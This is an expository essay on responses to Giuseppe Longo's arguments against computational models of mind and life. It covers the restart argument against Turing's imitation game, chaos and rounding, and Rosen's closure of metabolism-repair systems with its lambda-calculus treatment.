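# Responses to Giuseppe Longo's arguments against computational models of life, mind and AI

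## What Longo argues and who has answered

Giuseppe Longo, born in Rome in 1947, is an Italian mathematician and logician. He worked for about twenty years on the mathematics of programming languages, first in Pisa and then in Paris. He has since criticized computationalism, the view that minds, and in some versions living things, work by carrying out computations. Many biologists speak of a genetic program, and many cognitive scientists describe thought as information processing. Longo argues that these descriptions use the terms of computer science without their precise content. In his view, a computer can imitate many natural processes, often very usefully, without modelling them.

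Longo distinguishes a model, which tries to capture what makes a process happen, from an imitation, which only reproduces how it looks. He takes the contrast from two papers by Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found the theory of computing. In 1950 Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a machine answers typed questions and tries to pass for a human being. The machine does not have to work as a brain does. Two years later Turing published equations for chemicals that react and spread through an embryo, in order to explain how an organism gets its form. In an interview with the mathematician Cristian Calude, *Computations and Natural Sciences* (2014), Longo described the game as a way of deceiving an observer and the equations as a genuine model.

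### From programming languages to organisms

Longo graduated from the University of Pisa in 1971 with a thesis on the complexity of computing recursive functions, the functions on whole numbers that a definite procedure can work out. According to Longo's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), he taught at Pisa until 1990, became full professor of computer science there in 1987, and spent research periods at Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. In November 1990 he became a research director of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. That year he also founded the journal *Mathematical Structures in Computer Science*, which he edited until 2015.

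In these years Longo worked on the lambda-calculus, a notation for defining and applying functions, and type theory, which sorts expressions into kinds so that, for example, a function defined on numbers cannot be applied to a sentence. His 1991 book with Andrea Asperti, *Categories, Types and Structures*, comes from this period. He was therefore already a specialist in these formalisms when he began to dispute their scope.

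During the 1990s Longo turned to the foundations of mathematics, particularly how ideas such as the continuous line relate to perception and movement. In *Réponse*, a reply to commentators, Longo (2002) recalls a failed idea that helps explain the change. Certain type theories permit circular definitions, in which the whole helps to define its own parts. He wondered whether this circularity could explain why three bodies that attract one another by gravity move unpredictably, since the path of each depends on the other two. He examined the nine equations of the problem and found no connection. The equations are logically simple, but the difficulty lies in the geometry of the trajectories, which the logic of circular definitions did not help explain.

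Physicists and biologists became Longo's main collaborators. With the physicist Francis Bailly he wrote *Mathematics and the Natural Sciences* (2011, first published in French in 2006), which compares the mathematical principles that organise physics with those that biology might need. In *Perspectives on Organisms* (2014), he and Maël Montévil tried to develop a theory of the organism to complement the theory of evolution. From 2013 to 2019 Longo also held an adjunct post at the medical school of Tufts University in Boston.

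In *Le cauchemar de Prométhée*, Longo (2023) brought his criticisms of biology and technology together for a wider public. The book criticizes the principle that "everything is information, everything is program". Longo traces this principle from early twentieth-century mathematics into early AI and the biology of the genetic program, and adds that later AI, which learns from large collections of data, is not free of it either. He does not object to the machines themselves. In the 2002 reply, he called them indispensable to science and said he hoped his criticism would lead to better computational models.

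### Three ways of describing a computer

A Turing machine is the abstract computer that Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of rules that determine what the head writes and whether it moves left or right. To add 3 and 2, one can write three strokes on the tape, leave one square blank, and write two more. The head moves right until it reaches the blank square, fills it with a stroke, continues to the end of the row and erases the last stroke, leaving five. None of the rules refers to addition, and they work for any two whole numbers.

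The American logician Alonzo Church had already introduced the lambda-calculus in 1932. In it, a function is written as an expression with a gap for its input, and computing means substituting the input into the gap. For example, the function "λx. x + 1", applied to 4, becomes 4 + 1 and then 5. In the pure form of the calculus, even the numbers are functions. The calculus has no tape or head, as a Turing machine does, yet Turing and others proved that the two systems compute exactly the same functions on whole numbers. In *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"*, Longo describes how logicians came to regard this class of functions as an absolute, independent of any formalism. He thinks this success encouraged people to look for the same absolute in the brain and the genome.

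"Discrete-state machine" is Turing's own later name, from his 1950 paper, for a machine that moves in separate steps between exactly defined states, as a digital computer does. Turing stressed that anyone who knows such a machine's present state and rules can predict all its future states. He contrasted it with the physical universe, where moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Physicists now call this sensitivity to initial conditions, meaning that differences too small to measure grow until they change the whole course of a system.

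### Two theses under one name

The Church–Turing thesis holds that whatever a person can calculate by following a definite procedure, a Turing machine can calculate too. Nobody can prove it outright, because "definite procedure" is an informal idea. The main evidence is that every serious attempt to make the idea precise has led to the same class of functions. Longo accepts the thesis without reservation for whole numbers and other discrete data, and in the interview he calls it "extremely robust".

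The physical Church–Turing thesis is a separate, stronger claim that a Turing machine can compute the behaviour of any physical process. Longo rejects it. People often move from the original Church–Turing thesis to the physical one without the further argument this step needs.

The sum of 3 and 2 has exact inputs, so everyone who computes it gets 5, whenever they do it. But if a gauge in a turbulent river gives the water's speed as 2.3 metres per second, the reading covers every speed from, say, 2.25 to 2.35, because a measurement is always an interval. Countless states of the river are compatible with that reading, and in turbulent water two of them soon diverge. The same reading can therefore be followed by quite different readings an hour later, and no rule assigns a single later number to 2.3. The Church–Turing thesis concerns functions on whole numbers, and the river's readings don't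 define such a function. The physical thesis needs the further assumption that natural processes behave like functions on exact data, which is a claim about physics and needs support from physics.

Longo rejects the physical thesis because he thinks most physical processes "do not define a mathematical function" at all, computable or otherwise. A more familiar objection is that nature might compute functions that no Turing machine can, and Longo says computationalists commonly misread him as making it. Where a process is stable enough to define a function, he leaves open whether that function is computable. He observes that if the accessible world were finite, one could list every input with its output, and the list would already be a program. The remaining question would be whether a shorter program could do the same work.

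How much the argument from measurement damages the physical thesis depends on what one expects the computer to do. If it must predict the actual future of a particular river from a particular reading, sensitivity to initial conditions defeats the thesis, but it also defeats a physicist who works with continuous equations and no computer. Longo concedes in the 2002 reply that continuous mathematics seldom allows the calculation either, but he says its advantage is that it supplies the concepts (fluctuation, singularity, critical state) that make the process intelligible. A defender of the physical thesis may claim only that a machine can follow the river's equations to any chosen precision from an exactly specified starting point. The argument from measurement does not apply to this weaker claim, and Longo grants that physicists write their equations with sums, products and other operations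 that a machine can carry out.

Longo's second argument bears more directly on the modest version. All the formalisms define the same class of computable functions on whole numbers. For real numbers, which physicists use to describe continuous space and time, mathematicians have proposed several theories of computation, and these do not define the same class of functions. Longo connects this difference with dimension. A computer can turn any pair of whole numbers into a single whole number and back again. For instance, it can send (m, n) to (m + n)(m + n + 1)/2 + n, which turns (3, 2) into 17. A theory of computation on discrete data can therefore treat a plane of points as a line. But no continuous and reversible mapping turns a continuous plane into a line, and physicists constantly rely on the difference between the two. Longo concludes that the Church–Turing thesis has no sound extension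 to the continuum. This is a good reason to deny that the support for the original thesis carries over to the physical thesis, but a weaker reason to think the physical thesis false, since one of the competing theories might still be the right one for physics.

Longo also argues, more playfully, in the interview that physical constants may be random. Almost all real numbers are random, in the sense that no program can generate their digits, so he bets that constants such as the speed of light are too, once the units are fixed. The bet assumes that the constants' values are like blind draws from the continuum, which nobody has shown. In any case, physicists calculate with a finite number of digits.

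### The three arguments

Longo's quarrel with computationalism takes three main forms, and his respondents have usually taken up one of them at a time.

Longo's oldest argument concerns physics and the brain. A digital machine reads its data exactly but rounds its results at every step. In an unstable system, this rounding can make the calculation diverge from the path the equations prescribe. Longo concludes that the machine has its own causal structure, which becomes apparent when one restarts it and it repeats the same results to the last digit.

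Longo's argument about biology depends on the idea of a phase space, the set of all states that a theory allows a system to be in. A physicist fixes this set before calculating anything, and a programmer must do the same. But according to Longo, evolution produces organisms and functions that nobody could have listed in advance, so randomness in biology extends to the set of possible states.

Longo's criticism of data-driven AI is the most recent of the three. He and Calude used a theorem about large collections of data to argue that very large databases must contain meaningless regularities simply because of their size. A program that finds patterns without a theory of their causes may therefore find many that give no information about the world.

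In *Spaces of imagination in the triangular relation*, Longo classes Turing's approach as an imitation of the brain but says that neural networks, the basis of present-day deep learning, grew out of a model of the brain in the 1950s. Given his own distinction between imitation and model, this is a concession, so his argument about discrete machines cannot simply be extended to systems that learn.

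### Who has responded

The most direct exchange took place in 2002, when the French journal *Intellectica* printed Longo's article on the imitation game with four commentaries and his reply. Two commentators, the AI researchers Jacques Pitrat and Daniel Kayser, raised objections. By Longo's account, Kayser pointed out that a sufficiently complicated program is also unpredictable in practice, and Pitrat that many real programs do not repeat themselves. Pitrat nevertheless agreed with Longo that the Turing test should be abandoned. The physicist Mioara Mugur-Schächter took the criticism of the game further than Longo had, and the philosopher Jean Lassègue welcomed the article. Lassègue and Longo later returned to Turing's legacy in the same journal with *Actualité de Turing* (Longo and Lassègue, 2020), and Lassègue wrote the preface to the 2023 book.

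The best-known respondents among biologists are people who work with Longo. In Paolo Bartolini's *Interview with Giuseppe Longo*, Longo describes his exchanges with the cancer researchers Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein as central to his work in biology, and he blames the loose use of computing terms for holding back cancer research. In 2016, Soto and Longo edited a special issue of a biophysics journal on new theoretical approaches to the organism. These collaborations are evidence that working biologists find Longo's ideas useful, but they are not independent confirmation that the ideas are right.

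Philosophers of mind have mostly argued about this with people other than Longo. In 1998 Tim van Gelder proposed that cognition is better understood through dynamical systems, which change continuously, than through computation, and a journal debate followed. Longo cites that debate in his 2002 reply, partly to disagree with the participants closest to his own view, because even they supposed that a digital machine could always approximate a continuous system. Replies to van Gelder apply to Longo's first argument only where the two positions overlap.

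Media and cultural theorists chiefly use Longo's work as a resource. Longo (2019) addressed a personal letter to Turing in *Quantifying the World and Its Webs*, published in the journal *Theory, Culture & Society*. His later essay on large language models, *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, contrasts the correlations these systems produce with the novelty that evolution and human beings produce, and discusses the politics of a "digital empire". Philosophers of technology who share these worries tend to build on his work and seldom test its mathematics.

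Criticism that names Longo is scarce, and the clearest example is more than twenty years old. This may be partly because he often publishes in French and in journals that few computer scientists read. Fuller objections exist, but they usually address someone else, such as the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued on different grounds that no machine can simulate an organism completely.

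## Can a computer imitate a continuous process?

In the 2002 *Intellectica* article, Longo treats Turing's imitation game as a contest between two kinds of physical system, a discrete-state machine and a brain. Turing himself wrote that the brain is certainly not a discrete-state machine, because a small error in the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to what follows. He thought the typed answers would hide this difference, since the interrogator receives only finite strings of characters and a digital machine can print any finite string. Longo argues from Turing's own mathematical assumptions, without entering into the philosophy of mind, that the difference still shows.

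### The restart argument

Longo replaces the human player with a double pendulum, a very unstable system in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Its opponent is a computer that solves the pendulum's equations, and the interrogator receives both players' positions as numbers. After one round nobody can tell which is which, because the two paths differ but neither is more realistic. The interrogator then has both players start again from the same conditions, say 3 and 7. The computer starts from exactly 3 and 7, makes the same rounding errors and retraces its path to the last digit. An experimenter can only release the pendulum within a small interval around those values, so it eventually follows a different path. The precision of the instruments doesn't change this, because the instability magnifies differences too small for any instrument to detect.

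A one-line formula can produce this kind of instability. The logistic map turns a number x between 0 and 1 into kx(1−x), and scientists use it for quantities whose growth sets off an opposing reaction. With k = 4 it is chaotic. A run that starts from 0.3 goes to 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84 and then to 0.5376. A second run might start from 0.3000001.

| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.3000001 |
|---|---|---|
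| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84000016 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04338 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.877 |
| 23 | 0.863 | 0.075 |

School trigonometry shows why the two runs separate so quickly. If x is the square of the sine of an angle, then 4x(1−x) is the square of the sine of twice that angle. Each step therefore doubles the angle, and with it the gap between the two runs. A gap of about one ten-millionth, doubled 23 times, comes to nearly 1, so someone who measures the start of such a process to six decimal places cannot say where it will be two dozen steps later. But someone who reruns the computation from 0.3 gets exactly the same figures each time.

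Turing missed part of this when he wrote that, in a discrete-state machine, reasonably accurate knowledge of the state at one moment yields reasonably accurate knowledge of it any number of steps later. Longo's counterexample is a computer running the logistic map, which an observer cannot predict if they know its starting number only roughly. The machine is predictable only because its data are exact. Longo excuses the mistake because hardly anyone in 1950 had experience of computing such sequences.

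Exact data also let a computer do things that no physical system could. Longo mentions a website that animates three, six, nineteen or ninety-nine bodies moving under gravity in perfect figures of eight and flower patterns. Mathematicians found the starting conditions with great difficulty, and the computer repeats the orbits at every click. The pull of a small comet ten billion kilometres away would throw real bodies off these orbits.

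### Turing's random numbers

Turing himself had considered how a digital computer could imitate a continuous machine, the differential analyser, which solved equations with continuously turning parts and gave slightly variable answers. Turing suggested that if an interrogator asked for π, the digital computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely. Random choice also prevents the restart test from identifying the digital computer, because a machine that draws fresh random numbers no longer repeats itself.

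Longo replies that the trick changes what the machine is doing. A program that solves the pendulum's equations is meant to reproduce the law that governs the pendulum, while one that prints plausible random numbers represents no law and is meant only to be indistinguishable through the teleprinter. His distinction between model and imitation matters most here. He admits that the simple form of the restart argument uses "imitation" in a strong sense, usually associated with simulation, which requires the machine to run a model. Turing's game does not require a model, so Longo has to show separately that the weaker kind of imitation fails too.

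No known method can distinguish the record of a fair lottery or a series of dice throws from the output of a good random generator. Most unstable systems, however, are less predictable than a clock but more predictable than dice. Their past still carries some information about their future, and a mathematician who observes them can sometimes reconstruct the law and notice that random output does not obey it. A cleverer programmer will therefore solve the equations and add small random disturbances in the second round. Longo grants that this mixture may win, since it is often impossible to reconstruct a law from observations.

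As a last resort, Longo appeals to turbulent flows, which contain eddies that hold together far longer than a purely statistical theory would predict. He argues that random disturbances during the calculation will sometimes break up an eddy in a way that no real river could, much as a stone thrown into a whirlpool visibly comes from outside it. He bases this thesis on experience with numerical methods and has no theorem for it.

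The programmer can easily get around the thesis by disturbing only the starting values, by less than any gauge can detect, and then letting the equations run. Nothing outside the equations disturbs the eddies during the run, and the second path differs from the first for the same reason the river's does, because it began slightly elsewhere. Weather services do this when they run the same equations from many slightly different starting points to see how widely the forecasts spread. Longo mentions disturbed starting values, but his argument about broken eddies applies to disturbances made later. Such a program still contains the equations, though, so by his own definition it seems closer to a model than to an imitation. Longo can still say that the variation in the computer comes from a generator that somebody added, whereas in the river it belongs to the process. That is a real difference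 in causes, but an interrogator could not detect it from the printed numbers.

### Rounding and shadowing

A programmer can choose where to put random disturbances, but rounding is harder to avoid. Longo (2002) makes rounding central to his answer to the commentators, *Réponse : continu vs. discret mathématiques et régimes de causalité*. A computer that keeps sixteen digits makes an error of roughly one part in 10¹⁶ at each step. Under the logistic map the error doubles each time, and after some fifty steps it is as large as the numbers themselves. From then on the computed path no longer follows the exact path from the same starting point.

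Mathematical results known as shadowing lemmas offer a partial remedy. For sufficiently regular systems, they guarantee that an exact path of the continuous equations, starting from a slightly different point, stays close to the computed path. The computed path is still wrong for the starting point the programmer entered.

Longo stresses that although every computed path has a continuous path near it, a continuous path need not have a computed path near it, and for the logistic map some do not. One reason is that a machine with a fixed number of digits can produce only finitely many numbers, so it must eventually repeat one and then cycle, while a typical continuous path never repeats. Longo also cites work by the mathematician Tim Sauer on systems in which even the first guarantee fails. He concludes that the beautiful pictures of chaotic motion on a computer screen are qualitative imitations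 produced by an extraordinary amount of calculation.

For the imitation game, though, the direction that holds is the one that matters. The interrogator does not know the river's exact starting state, so if the computed path lies close to one that the river might have taken, no measurement will show it to be false. The failure of the converse matters to someone who wants a computer to reproduce every possible path, or to follow one particular path for ever, and a computationalist need not want either. Sauer's cases are more damaging, because in them the program may print a long history that the equations do not allow from any nearby start.

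### Kayser and Pitrat

Kayser and Pitrat, the two AI researchers among the commentators, objected to different parts of the argument. Their objections are known here through Longo's answers. Kayser mainly complained that Longo had treated continuous mathematics as reality when comparing it with the computer. π, for example, is no more a physical object than a computer's approximation to it. Longo agreed. Continuous and discrete mathematics, he wrote, are both ways of organising phenomena, and neither coincides with them. He prefers continuous mathematics for unstable processes because its inventors designed it to describe variation. To show that the restart argument does not depend on this preference, he proposed closing and reopening the sluices of a turbulent river with the most careful machinery available. The water will not repeat its course, whatever mathematics one uses to describe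 it.

This preserves the observation but weakens the contrast behind it. Everyone can agree that the river doesn't repeat itself and the computer does. But the conclusion that the computer leaves out the principle that makes the river unrepeatable also depends on continuous equations capturing that principle, and Kayser had questioned whether they do. Longo allows that a mathematics not yet invented might do better in five thousand years, so his thesis is about the tools that scientists have now.

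Turing had already made Kayser's other point, that complicated programs are unpredictable in practice. Longo answers that a practical difficulty differs from a mathematically provable impossibility. Astronomers who show that Pluto's motion is chaotic, and its distant future therefore unpredictable, have learned more about Pluto than if they had only found the calculation too long. Longo's distinction is sound, but it supports his argument less than he needs, because he describes unpredictability as arising between observers and the world, not as a property of the world alone. An observer who sees only a program's output may be in much the same position as an astronomer observing Pluto.

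Longo conceded to Kayser that he took no position on what the brain is or which mathematics suits it best. The remark that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine was Turing's. Longo regards the brain as far more complex than any dynamical system that can be described mathematically at a single level. The 2002 article thus refutes one defence of the digital brain, the one based on the imitation game, but offers no rival theory of thinking.

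Pitrat disputed the premise that computers repeat themselves. Many real programs interact with a changing environment. Servers fail, batteries run down, processes on different machines finish in a different order, and some faults occur only occasionally. A programmer who wants unpredictability can also connect a physical source of random numbers, such as the background noise of a vacuum tube.

Longo agrees that Pitrat is perfectly right about practice. An astronomer who runs a complicated subroutine a thousand million million times will almost certainly meet errors or results that nobody can reproduce. But Longo thinks such accidents lie outside the theory of programming, whose purpose is repeatability, since nobody would buy software that worked differently on each machine. Unpredictability, by contrast, is part of the theory of dynamical systems. If AI researchers want to rely on irregular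 behaviour, Longo suggests, they should develop a theory of "perturbed" programs with its own results about unpredictability.

Language models are a good test of this exchange. They usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same question gets different answers. Operators can turn off the random choice and make the program always take the likeliest word, yet the answers may still vary. One cause is rounding. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 again, and so does adding a second 4. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total then rounds to 1,010. The order of such additions can change with the number of other requests the server is handling, and a tiny difference in the result may change which word the program chooses. This is Pitrat's kind of case, an ordinary program in daily use that does not repeat itself. Engineers can remove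 the variation by fixing the order of the additions, though this usually slows the program. That supports Longo's claim that a digital machine can always repeat itself exactly in principle, since no comparable fix would make a double pendulum do so.

The vacuum tube is harder for Longo to deal with. He replies that a computer with a physical source of randomness is "another machine", and that if the source is quantum, the machine is partly quantum. This is a fair point about Turing's definition, but it also means that anybody can avoid the restart argument by adding a small electronic component. The argument doesn't affect a theory on which the brain computes with noisy parts.

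The two sympathetic commentators challenged the argument less. Mugur-Schächter, who works on quantum mechanics, asked how an experimenter would set up the game, and Longo welcomed the question because he thought it exposed further arbitrary assumptions in the comparison of people with machines. Lassègue offered his own interpretation of Turing. His *Doing Justice to the Imitation Game* presents the 1950 paper as work in progress on the notion of form and rejects the common view of it as the founding text of strong AI, the doctrine that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind.

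### Does exact repetition matter?

A river that never repeats itself may still follow computable laws. In 2012 the computer scientists Pablo Arrighi and Gilles Dowek argued for the physical Church–Turing thesis by assuming that a finite region of space holds only a limited density of information and that information travels at a limited speed. A simplified case shows why these assumptions matter. If each cell in a row has finitely many possible states and responds at each tick only to its near neighbours, a finite table gives the next state of every cell, and a Turing machine can look it up. Arrighi and Dowek were defending a general claim about physics, not answering Longo's reading of the game.

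Longo had dismissed earlier "proofs" of this kind in a footnote to the 2002 article. He wrote that they tacitly assume the universe is an enormous machine of the sort Laplace imagined, whose whole future can be predicted from its present state. Arrighi and Dowek at least state their assumptions openly. But one of these, a limit on the density of information, is close to the point in dispute, because it gives up a continuum in which every interval contains infinitely many distinct starting states. If Longo rejects that assumption, their conclusion gives him no independent reason to change his mind.

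If he accepts it, the restart test still gives the same result. A pendulum with an astronomically large but finite number of states would not repeat itself, because no experimenter could reset it exactly, yet a Turing machine could compute how it evolves from each state. Failure to repeat in the laboratory therefore does not prove that a process is uncomputable, and Longo would need his separate argument that measurements do not define a function.

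Computationalism can also be true if the brain is not digital. Some computers are analog and work with continuously varying quantities, as the differential analyser did, and others load no program. A computationalist may accept everything Turing said about nerve impulses and still hold that the brain processes information, provided its causal organisation matches some model of computation. Philosophers have long used this reply against those who, like van Gelder, contrast dynamical systems with computers, and it applies to Longo wherever he argues in the same way. The theory of Turing machines gives "computation" an exact meaning, however, and the more kinds of physical process the word covers, the less informative it is to say that the brain computes. Broadening the word therefore strengthens Longo's complaint that cognitive scientists borrow the vocabulary of computing without its content.

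The claim that a machine could do what a mind does is about function, and exact repetition is irrelevant to most functions. A chess master who meets the same position on two days may choose different moves, and both may be good. A program that always chose the same good move would not play worse as a result. Longo proposes a version of his test for people, in which a person and a machine answer a thousand questions, each in a few lines, and answer them again the next day. He says the person's wording will change and only a continuity of meaning will remain. He calls random variation in a machine's replies more of a swindle than a mathematical counter-strategy, because the real issue is meaning. But a language model can now vary its wording while keeping the same meaning, so a change of wording no longer identifies the human being. If the machine still lacks something, the evidence will have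 to come from what its answers mean, which the restart argument deliberately leaves aside.

Small variations do have a function in some processes. Turing's equations for the embryo are an example. If the chemicals start out perfectly evenly spread, a computer that treats every cell alike will keep them that way, and no pattern will appear. In an embryo, molecular fluctuations supply the slight unevenness needed to start the process. In a simulation, the programmer adds small random numbers at the start, and spots or stripes then form. A repeatable list of pseudo-random numbers is enough, and running the simulation again from the same list gives exactly the same pattern.

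## Can an organism be computed?

In a simulation of Turing's embryo, the programmer supplies the reaction rules, and they stay fixed. A living cell has to make the enzymes that carry out its reactions and replace them as they wear out. Robert Rosen thought this made organisms impossible to compute. Mossio, Longo and Stewart argued in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009) that Rosen's reason was mistaken. Longo also doubts that an organism can be computed, but his reason has to do with evolution.

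### Rosen's closed loop

Rosen worked on metabolism-repair systems, or (M,R)-systems, from the 1950s and gave his best-known account of them in *Life Itself* (1991). He borrowed two terms from Aristotle. The material cause of a product is the material it comes from, and the efficient cause is what transforms that material. When a cell breaks down sugar, the sugar is a material cause and the enzyme is an efficient cause. Rosen wrote both as parts of a mathematical function.

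| Equation | What happens in the cell |
|---|---|
| f(A) = B | Metabolism, f, turns nutrients A into products B |
| Φ(B) = f | Repair, Φ, uses those products to rebuild f |
| β(f) = Φ | Replication, β, uses f to rebuild Φ |

Metabolism needs f, repair needs Φ, and replication needs β, but none of these equations explains where the function it needs comes from. A fourth equation would be needed to produce β, and so on forever. Rosen stopped the regress by letting the products B serve as β, so that the last equation becomes B(f) = Φ. The system then takes its nutrients from outside and makes all its catalysts itself. He called this "closure to efficient causation" and regarded it as the defining property of life.

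B can do this job only if exactly one repair function Φ turns the given product into f, as Soto-Andrade, Jaramillo and colleagues explain in *Ouroboros avatars*. The product and f then determine Φ. But if the theory admits every possible function, the condition fails whenever B has more than one possible value, because one can change what Φ does to another value while it still turns the given product into f. Rosen never found a concrete example that met his condition.

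Soto-Andrade and colleagues use a miniature arithmetic in which the loop of metabolism, repair and replication can close. The only numbers are 0, 1 and 2, and counting past 2 leads back to 0, so 2 × 2 = 1. The only functions are "multiply by 0", "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 2". Each is named after its multiplier, so the same digit can stand for food, a product or a catalyst. Let the food be 1 and let f, the metabolic function, be 2. The product is then 2 × 1 = 2. Repair has to turn this 2 into f, which is also 2, and only multiplication by 1 does that, so the repair function Φ is 1. Replication has to turn f into Φ, or 2 into 1, and only multiplication by 2 does that. The loop closes because the product of metabolism is also 2 and can therefore act as the replicator.

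Rosen concluded from closure that no Turing machine can simulate an organism. In his account, one can always take a machine apart so that a component with two roles becomes two components, each with its own states. In the closed loop, B is both a product and a catalyst. If a programmer splits B in two, the catalyst needs its own maker, that maker needs another, and the regress returns. Rosen also required a simulating machine to stop after finitely many steps with the answer on its tape, and a machine in such a regress never does.

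Yet anyone can do the arithmetic of 0, 1 and 2 on paper. A follower of Rosen may correctly reply that digits do not metabolise, but then whatever makes an organism uncomputable must be something the three equations leave out.

### A function that returns itself

Mossio, Longo and Stewart translated the equations into the lambda-calculus, in whose pure form a function may take itself as its input. For example, the term K = λx.λy.x takes an input x and returns a function that ignores its own input and gives back x, so (K5)8 is 5. A fixed point of K is a term F that K leaves unchanged, which means F = KF. A standard term called Y, the fixed-point operator, produces a fixed point for any term, including K. Applying F to itself gives FF, which equals (KF)F because F = KF. K discards its second input, so the result is F. In an ordinary programming language, F is a function whose only instruction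 is to return itself, and a computer can run it easily.

Mossio and colleagues treat Rosen's loop in the same way. They write fA for f(A) and substitute the first and third equations into the second to get a single condition, ((fA)f)(fA) = f. They then define G = λx.((xA)x)(xA). The condition becomes Gf = f, so f is a fixed point of G and can be written with Y as f = YG. The products and the repair function follow as B = fA and Φ = Bf. Since a computer can evaluate terms of the lambda-calculus, closure as Rosen wrote it is computable.

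The equations are very easy to solve, however. If f, B and Φ are all the little term F, then FA = F and FF = F, so all three equations hold whatever A is. An organism built on this plan would have no distinct parts and would respond to sugar and poison in the same way. The paper's own term does include the food, but it behaves worse when run. To evaluate ((fA)f)(fA), a computer must first work out the leading f, which unfolds into the same expression with another f in front, so no usable function ever emerges. In the standard mathematical models of the calculus, such a term has the value "undefined". Mossio and colleagues acknowledge that their solution runs in cycles that never halt. They offer it as an existence proof, add that the equations have unlimited further solutions, and leave others to find one that resembles a metabolism.

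They also doubt that Rosen's replication step fits the chemistry. If f stands roughly for enzymes and Φ for nucleic acids, the equation B(f) = Φ means that the cell makes nucleic acids out of enzymes. Enzymes help build nucleic acids but are not their raw material. The paper therefore proposes looser equations, in which each step may draw on any plausible resource, and a practical project in which three programs write one another in a circle.

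Some of Rosen's defenders based their case against computability on impredicativity, which means defining a thing by reference to a collection that already contains it. Mossio and colleagues answer that Rosen's loop is only recursive, like many ordinary programs, and that impredicative systems can be computable. Their example is System F, an impredicative logic that computer scientists have used in designing programming languages. The cognitive scientists Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had argued that impredicativity rules out computation, later accepted that impredicative systems can be computable.

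Rosen distinguished a model, whose causes match those of the living system, from a simulation, which turns the system's working parts into data for a machine to process. Mossio and colleagues still agree with him that in the modelling sense "life itself" is "definitely not computable", because no computer builds its own processor by running a program. Longo's contrast between models and imitations leads to much the same conclusion. The 2009 paper therefore removes a supposed mathematical barrier to simulating closure without undermining Longo's wider position.

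### Replies to the lambda-calculus version

The most direct reply to Mossio, Longo and Stewart came a year later from Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*. They regard closure as uncontroversial, since an organism has to make its own catalysts, and think the confusion lies in the logic Rosen used to achieve it. According to Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, Cárdenas and colleagues object that the lambda-calculus version confuses B, the whole output of metabolism, with b, the part that acts as a catalyst. They also point out that Rosen's definition of computability requires the machine to halt.

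The complaint about B and b is fair. In Rosen's construction the replicator is the operation that recovers Φ from the product, and it exists only where the uniqueness condition holds. Mossio and colleagues drop that condition and let B act on f directly, which is why a term as empty as F can pass for an organism. The point about halting helps Rosen less. Gatherer and Galpin note that his definition is not the usual one, because computability theory includes programs that run forever on some inputs. Operating systems are meant to run indefinitely, and a metabolism also has to keep running for the organism to stay alive.

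Gatherer and Galpin, a virologist and a computer scientist, built their own simulation. They read Rosen's diagram as three enzyme reactions, with B as both product and catalyst, and let the enzymes decay. With the supply of A held at 1,000 molecules, one set of reaction rates led to a steady state of about 577 molecules of Φ, 495 of B and 286 of f. With other rates, the averaged equations predicted that the system would survive, but a run that included chance events stopped permanently at time 500. The loop cannot restart if two of the three catalysts happen to run out at the same time. Gatherer and Galpin call this behaviour life-like but do not claim to have refuted Rosen, because his followers can object that any simulation passes through a series of states and that (M,R)-systems have none.

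Korbak, in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, turns that defence into a criticism, though of Rosen rather than Longo. Rosen's argument works only for systems that do not change in time and do not depend on their material, and Korbak thinks nobody who studies living things as embodied and developing should accept either assumption. Once the equations include time, the circularity disappears. Today's enzymes come from yesterday's repair, which relied on the enzymes of the day before, and a computer can follow that sequence one step at a time. However, a programmer has to supply the initial enzymes, which a real cell inherited from its ancestors.

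Later work keeps closure and changes the rest of Rosen's scheme. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, build on a successor to the scheme by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr. Hofmeyr adds information, such as the sequence that specifies which protein a cell makes, and no longer needs Rosen's uniqueness condition. López-Díaz and colleagues give each process its own time scale, by Korbak's method, and represent the result as automata that have memories and exchange messages. The memory counts how often each catalyst has worked, and after a fixed number of uses the system enters a state called death. They conclude that life is "hypercomputational", or beyond the power of a Turing machine. But a Turing machine can easily count to a fixed number, and it can imitate several automata by taking their steps in turn. Their conclusion depends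 on separate theoretical work about networks whose members can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

Other modellers think Rosen's puzzle is less deep than either side supposes. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) observes that autocatalytic sets (networks of molecules that catalyse one another's production) seem to solve the regress trivially. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that closure does not follow from Rosen's construction and should be treated as a hypothesis to test on particular organisms. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still defends Rosen's conclusion. It grants that each metabolic reaction may be mechanical but holds that their closure is not, and that no computation can capture it. Given the lambda-calculus result, anyone who holds this view has to explain what closure involves beyond a set of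 functions that produce one another.

### Functions that nobody can list

At the end of the 2009 paper, Longo and his co-authors suggested that a full model of life might be uncomputable for other reasons, such as the turbulence inside a cell, but admitted that they had no formal argument for this. Longo made a different argument in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), written with Montévil and the American theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. Rosen had asked how an organism holds together at a given moment, whereas Longo, Montévil and Kauffman ask how new kinds of organism arise. Their argument would hold even if every existing cell were computable.

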